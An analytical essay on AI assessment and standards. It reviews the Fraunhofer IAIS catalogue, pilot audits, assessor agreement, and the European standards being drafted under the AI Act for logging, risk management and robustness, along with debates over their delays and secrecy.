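The Fraunhofer Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Alliance's *Use Cases for Trustworthy AI* reports that many pilot projects have tested the IAIS catalogue successfully. Anna Schmitz, one of its authors, has also presented experience from pilots in a talk, *AI Assessment as a Building Block for Operationalizing the AI Act*. Detailed results do not seem to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how often an application failed or what the assessors disputed. In a press release, Fraunhofer IAIS (2025) calls the catalogue a kind of gold standard in Germany and reports that many companies already use it. An outside paper, *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023), describes the catalogue as the most comprehensive guideline its authors know, but warns that its size can make it cumbersome to use. A developer who wants to check every measure on data also has to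 go through all six dimensions.

*Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) reports two pilots of a different procedure in more detail. The researchers came from Volkswagen, the research centre DFKI and technical universities in Munich and Kaiserslautern. They divided the development of an AI system into steps, from specification to operation, and assigned to each step the relevant questions from the Commission's self-assessment list. The auditors chose the steps that mattered for a system, collected documents, interviewed staff and recommended improvements.

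The first pilot examined a program that recommends settings for a safety-relevant vehicle component. Engineers choose from a ranked list and apply the settings by hand. The auditors found that the interface did not clearly show how uncertain the recommendations were, and that nobody logged which ones the engineers chose. They suggested occasionally shuffling the list to see whether engineers would pick the top entry even when a better one was further down. They also asked the developers to document thresholds for acceptable performance under different conditions. An audit against the IAIS catalogue would have required such thresholds at an early stage, but this system was already close to market, and some of the data and models from its development were no longer accessible.

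The second pilot concerned GARMI, a robot that assists elderly people. Its vision system watches a patient's face during rehabilitation exercises and stops the exercise if it recognises pain. The project had undergone a substantial ethical analysis, but its work on data and models had not yet produced enough records to audit the whole system. The auditors could mainly specify what the developers should document for the next round.

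The auditors examined only two systems, both from members of their own research consortium, and reported no error rates. The lessons are still plausible, and they apply to the IAIS catalogue too. Benbouzid and colleagues conclude that an audit should begin early and that some systems are not auditable at all. They also warn that audits rely heavily on the audited organisation's own specifications, which can leave blind spots. Auditors can design extra tests to find these, but this makes the results of different audits harder to compare.

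### Language models and agents

The catalogue was written before chatbots became widespread. Its language metrics include perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text, and BLEU, which compares a machine translation with a human one, but neither measures whether a chatbot's answer is true.

IAIS has since extended the method to products built on large general-purpose models in *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024). On its page *Studies and white papers*, the institute stresses that an assessor must also consider the risks of the underlying model. This is sensible but hard to carry out, because the original catalogue requires documentation of where the training data came from, and a company that rents a model from another firm often cannot supply that documentation.

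The catalogue is difficult to apply to agents because, unless stated otherwise, it assumes that an application contains one AI component. An assessor can examine several components separately, but the catalogue does not address how they interact. An agent may combine several models and feed the output of one into another, so its worst errors could come from interactions between components that each pass their own assessment. IAIS does not appear to have published an edition for agents, and there is little work elsewhere to draw on. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that examine how the parts of AI systems work together, found that the work was fragmented and that most performance evaluations still focused on the model.

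### Fixed thresholds or case-by-case judgement

One objection to this method is that it leaves so much to judgement that the verdict depends on the assessor. One assessor may accept 85 percent in dim light, while another insists on 90. A developer could then look for a lenient assessor, and two apps with the same verdict might differ greatly in quality.

Poretschkin and colleagues reply, much as BSI does for AIC4, that no single threshold suits every application. They cite a recommendation that translations of social media posts should score at least 35 out of 100 on BLEU, and translations of medical letters at least 45. Thresholds for fairness are even harder to set. Schmitz, Akila and colleagues (2022), in *The why and how of trustworthy AI*, count more than 20 proposed fairness metrics and note that no official body has determined which to use for a given application or what values are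 acceptable.

The reply is a valid objection to a single threshold for all AI systems, but not to thresholds for particular uses. The BLEU example shows that somebody can set those.

Nobody seems to have measured how often assessors using the IAIS catalogue agree. The nearest evidence comes from *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), in which two assessors scored 30 instances of security controls from 0 to 3, using the same scoring guide and list of admissible evidence. Their scores were identical in 60 percent of cases and differed by at most one level in 96.7 percent. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily large disagreements counted. The assessors sometimes disagreed about controls that the documentation described but the software did not enforce.

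This is decent agreement for a general picture of a system, but a difference of one level can change the verdict if the pass mark lies between the two scores. The sample is also small. Assessors who use the IAIS catalogue must also judge the choice of metrics, boundaries and targets, so they may well agree less often.

Common procedures could narrow the differences between audits, but they wouldn't settle what counts as good enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for audits of leading AI companies, warns that inconsistent methods can produce unreliable results, though it would still let auditors change the scope when they discover something important.

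Poretschkin himself has supported going further. He co-wrote *Welche Zertifizierung ist hilfreich für Verbraucher\*innen?* (Baeva, Brunner et al., 2023), a paper on voluntary AI certificates that calls for minimum standards for different contexts of use and for independent testing. It warns that companies that assess themselves may set thresholds too low or pick convenient criteria. These measures are the best answer to the objection. For skin-lesion apps, a medical body could fix a minimum detection rate and the lighting conditions in which it applies, and assessors could use their judgement on risks that no figure covers.

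## European standards for the AI Act

Unlike the voluntary catalogues from BSI and Fraunhofer, the AI Act, in force since August 2024, is binding. The EU relies on European standards to turn the Act's general duties into requirements that a provider can test.

For high-risk systems, Articles 9 to 15 cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for meeting these duties. The articles contain hardly any figures. Article 9, for example, requires providers to define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose and then test the system against them, but it sets no thresholds itself.

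### From the law to the test

Under EU product law since 1985, legislators have set "essential requirements" and standards bodies have worked out the technical details. The European Commission explained this in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

The process starts with a request from the European Commission. The Commission sent its first request on AI in May 2023 and replaced it in 2025, after the Act had become law. It asked CEN and CENELEC to cover ten areas, including logging, accuracy and robustness, according to its guide to the standards. The two organisations had set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021 to write AI standards. National standards bodies appoint the committee's experts. Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law, but they do not draft standards or vote.

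A finished draft, marked prEN, goes to the national bodies for an "enquiry", in which anyone can comment. After revisions and a vote, CEN and CENELEC adopt it as a European standard, marked EN. The Commission then checks the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Providers that follow a cited standard gain a "presumption of conformity" with the requirements it covers, so an authority that doubts their compliance has to prove that they don't comply. Providers may use another method, but then they must show that it meets the requirements.

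The presumption matters because often nobody outside the company checks a system before it reaches the market. Under Article 43, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as programs that rank job applicants, assess their own conformity. Providers of biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless they have applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. A lax standard for face recognition could therefore both weaken the requirements and let providers skip the outside check.

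The Commission's review is meant to prevent this. Its checklist requires a standard to be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Tests should be reproducible and make compliance objectively verifiable, and requirements should concern the product, not the provider's competence or resources. These criteria nearly define a testable requirement, although the checklist, as the Commission describes it, does not demand a pass level. In February 2025 about a dozen officials applied the checklist to all the drafts and found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, their scope and how they fit together.

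### How long to keep a log

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs should help people spot dangerous situations, follow the system's performance after sale and monitor its operation. The article specifies which events to record only for some biometric systems. Much of the missing detail is in CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, whose first part, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment in May 2026.

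The draft defines an event as any change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that fails to occur. Examples include a drop in prediction accuracy and a change in security status. Traceability means that an authority or the provider can reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An auditor could test this by picking a past decision and trying to reconstruct it.

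The provider chooses a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose, then answers set questions about each hazardous situation it has identified. One question is whether the harm would be irreversible. If so, the provider must keep the logs for as long as it may take to identify and attribute the harm.

Suppose a program wrongly rejects a job applicant. She can't get that job back, and she may learn only two years later that the program rejected many people like her. The Act requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, but under the draft, six months would be too short in this case. An auditor can ask whether the harm is irreversible, how long it would take to discover, and whether the provider keeps the logs that long.

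The provider still answers the first two questions itself, so it can avoid the longer period by classifying a lost job as reversible. However, an auditor who disagrees can dispute that classification, whereas Article 12 alone provides no specific claim to dispute. Logging is also relatively easy to audit, since the 2022 white paper already listed traceability among the most auditable aspects of AI.

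### Acceptable risk without a level

Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks until the remaining risks are acceptable. The draft standard for this duty, prEN 18228, also went out for comment in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) treats risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, alongside injury. Providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

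Most of the draft covers how a provider chooses and applies its criteria. Management adopts a policy, and the provider sets criteria for each remaining risk and for the overall risk. The provider identifies hazards, including those from foreseeable misuse. It then estimates the risks, reduces them according to a hierarchy of measures, and tests the system against a written plan. It must also consider the "state of the art", which the draft defines as generally accepted good practice, not the latest research.

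The maker of a skin-lesion app therefore could not simply declare it acceptable to miss 15 percent of melanomas. If good practice among comparable apps were to detect 90 percent, a target of 85 percent would be hard to defend. The state of the art can set a minimum that rises as practice improves, but only where similar products exist. For a new kind of system, the provider's own criterion may be the only one available.

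This is closer to the IAIS catalogue, which requires developers to justify their targets, than to AIC4, which lets providers choose them more freely. But the legal effect would be much greater, because if the Commission cites the standard, a provider that has followed the process will benefit from the presumption of conformity even though it chose the level itself.

prEN 18228 may not satisfy the Commission's checklist, because the draft consists mostly of process requirements and leaves open the most important choice, which is how much risk is acceptable. In its defence, Article 9 itself requires a process, and one can argue, as BSI does for AIC4, that no single level suits every use. These points are sound, but an auditor still cannot determine from the draft alone whether a system is safe enough.

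### Accuracy and robustness

Article 15, like the 2021 draft, requires "appropriate" accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Providers must state the accuracy metrics and levels in the instructions for use. The article defines robustness as resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It covers deliberate attacks, such as manipulated training data or misleading inputs, under cybersecurity, and the Commission has requested separate specifications for robustness and cybersecurity. The Commission must also encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which suggests that legislators knew these were missing.

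JTC 21 originally planned prEN 18229 in two parts, with logging, transparency and human oversight in Part 1 and accuracy and robustness in Part 2. The risk management draft still cites Part 1 under its original, longer title, but the version of Part 1 that appeared in the same month is called "Logging" and has no chapters on transparency or human oversight. Its page headers carry a different number, prEN 18226-1, apparently by mistake. The numbers of the other parts differ between catalogues, so the title is a safer guide than the number.

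JTC 21 can draw on the methods in ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, a technical report from 2021, describes three approaches: statistical methods measure performance on test data, formal methods prove a property mathematically, and empirical methods rely on trials and expert judgement. The second part, a standard from 2023, explains how to use formal methods. It covers properties such as stability, which means that the network's decision stays the same across a defined range of inputs, and sensitivity, which is how much the output varies over that range.

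A requirement based on stability could be that, for at least *q* percent of the test images, the network must assign the same class to every version whose brightness differs from the original by at most *b*. ISO/IEC 24029 provides ways to check this but no values for *q* and *b*. Formal methods are also hard to apply to large networks, so most providers will have to test a sample of brightness levels, which gives an estimate rather than a guarantee.

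Those values would have to come from standards for particular uses, such as dermatology apps. Until those standards exist, "appropriate" robustness will depend largely on the provider's own risk criteria under Article 9.

### One standard cited so far

CEN and CENELEC missed the April and August 2025 deadlines for the standards. EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the whole process. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the two bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October through the Commission's Implementing Decision 2026/2274. In early December it was still the only standard cited for the AI Act.

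EN 18286 changes little for an auditor who wants to know how well a system works, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) introduced it with the words "This standard changes everything." EVS, Estonia's standards body, explains that the standard helps companies show conformity with Article 17 in particular. The draft released for comment in October 2025, reproduced in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has chapters on responsibilities, staff competence, suppliers, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Article 17 requires procedures for most of these. A provider that follows EN 18286 gains a presumption of conformity for its procedures, but not for the accuracy and robustness of its system, which Article 15 covers.

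The EU has responded to the delays by postponing the duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) lists the late standards in its recitals as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. According to the National Law Review, stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit assessment, must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI in products such as medical devices and toys must comply from 2 August 2028.

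Even the new timetable is tight. CEN's catalogue lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the logging standard. EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to citation. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the logging standard around the end of August 2027, which would leave providers of stand-alone systems about three months to apply it with legal certainty.

### Speed against consensus

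In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up work on the standards. A small group of experts would finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard could be published directly after a favourable enquiry, without the usual formal vote. EN 18286 still went through a formal vote, which closed in June 2026.

Standards bodies are not elected, so their claim to legitimacy rests mainly on consensus. Drafting in a small group weakens that claim, and skipping a vote removes the last chance to reject a text that has changed since the comments. Organisations with few staff probably lose most, because they cannot follow every meeting and depend on the formal stages.

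The argument for speed is that without standards, providers have to guess what the law requires, and large companies can afford more lawyers to help them. National bodies also still see and vote on every draft in the enquiry. The argument was strong when the duties were due to apply in August 2026, but it is weaker now that legislators have postponed them by more than a year, particularly for the standards on risk and robustness, where a poor compromise would do the most damage.

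The Commission wants faster standards in general, and in October 2026 it proposed replacing the law that governs European standardisation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). The proposal would also give smaller companies more representation (EUbusiness, 2026, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*). Parliament and the member states still have to agree, so it will probably come too late for the first AI standards.

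### Engineers and fundamental rights

Standards bodies have long experience with brakes and electrical insulation, where they can measure harm. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) argues that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret these rights. It is a legal and political question how much a hiring program's rejection rates for men and women may differ, and a committee of technical experts has no special authority to answer it.

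The European Commission (2025) conceded in written answers to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that fundamental rights in a product safety law "might appear as a new challenge" for standards. In its defence, it pointed to the safeguards around the committee. The Commission decides whether to cite a standard, and Parliament or a member state can formally object after citation. The EU also pays consumer groups and trade unions to take part. ANEC, which represents consumers, receives an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work and has experts in every JTC 21 working group.

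Some evidence suggests that the Commission's oversight affects the content of the standards. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, argued in 2024 that the standards must address risks to people, whereas many existing standards address risks to the organisation. The Commission raised a similar objection to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management. It refused to accept the standard as sufficient for Article 17 because the standard uses "risk" in a different sense, so JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead. The draft prEN 18228 likewise excludes risks to the provider's own organisation from its scope.

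JTC 21 has also avoided some of the questions that Galvagna thinks it should not answer. Annex C of prEN 18228 deals with differences in the protection of fundamental rights and with criteria for acceptable interference, but it is "informative", which means that a provider can follow the standard without following the annex. This leaves the provider to decide how much unequal treatment is tolerable, although it has even less legitimacy than the committee and a financial interest in the answer. Authorities and courts can correct the provider's decision later, but if the Commission cites the standard, they will have to overcome the presumption of conformity. For rights, it would be better for legislators or an equality body to set the limit than for the committee or the provider to do so.

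### Drafting behind closed doors

Outsiders can comment on a draft but cannot follow how JTC 21 arrived at it. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) warns that all ongoing projects are confidential. Under CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, participants who share information that is not in the official minutes may not name the others present or their employers without consent. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed an expert.

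This secrecy makes it hard to tell who dominates the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55 percent of 143 members represented companies or consultancies and 9 percent represented civil society (Euronews, 2025). The Commission cites a later questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half. The two figures may be compatible, because an "independent" expert in the questionnaire could be a consultant in the other count. A public list of members and their employers would show which groups hold the most seats.

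Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It relied partly on a 2024 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission replied that the judgment applies only after a standard has been cited, and that releasing drafts and minutes would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards. In an April 2026 letter, Anjinho pointed out that the Court had not ruled on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

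The European Ombudsman closed her case on the development of EU standards for AI on 25 November 2026. Her decision, summarized in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission keeps standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their work, but encouraged it to use the means it has to make their procedures more transparent. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

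Her suggestions are not binding, and the Commission may be right about the law as it stands. But the public enquiry is a poor substitute for open minutes, because it shows people a text without the alternatives the committee rejected. Minutes of the work on prEN 18228 could show whether anyone proposed an acceptable level of risk, who opposed it and why.
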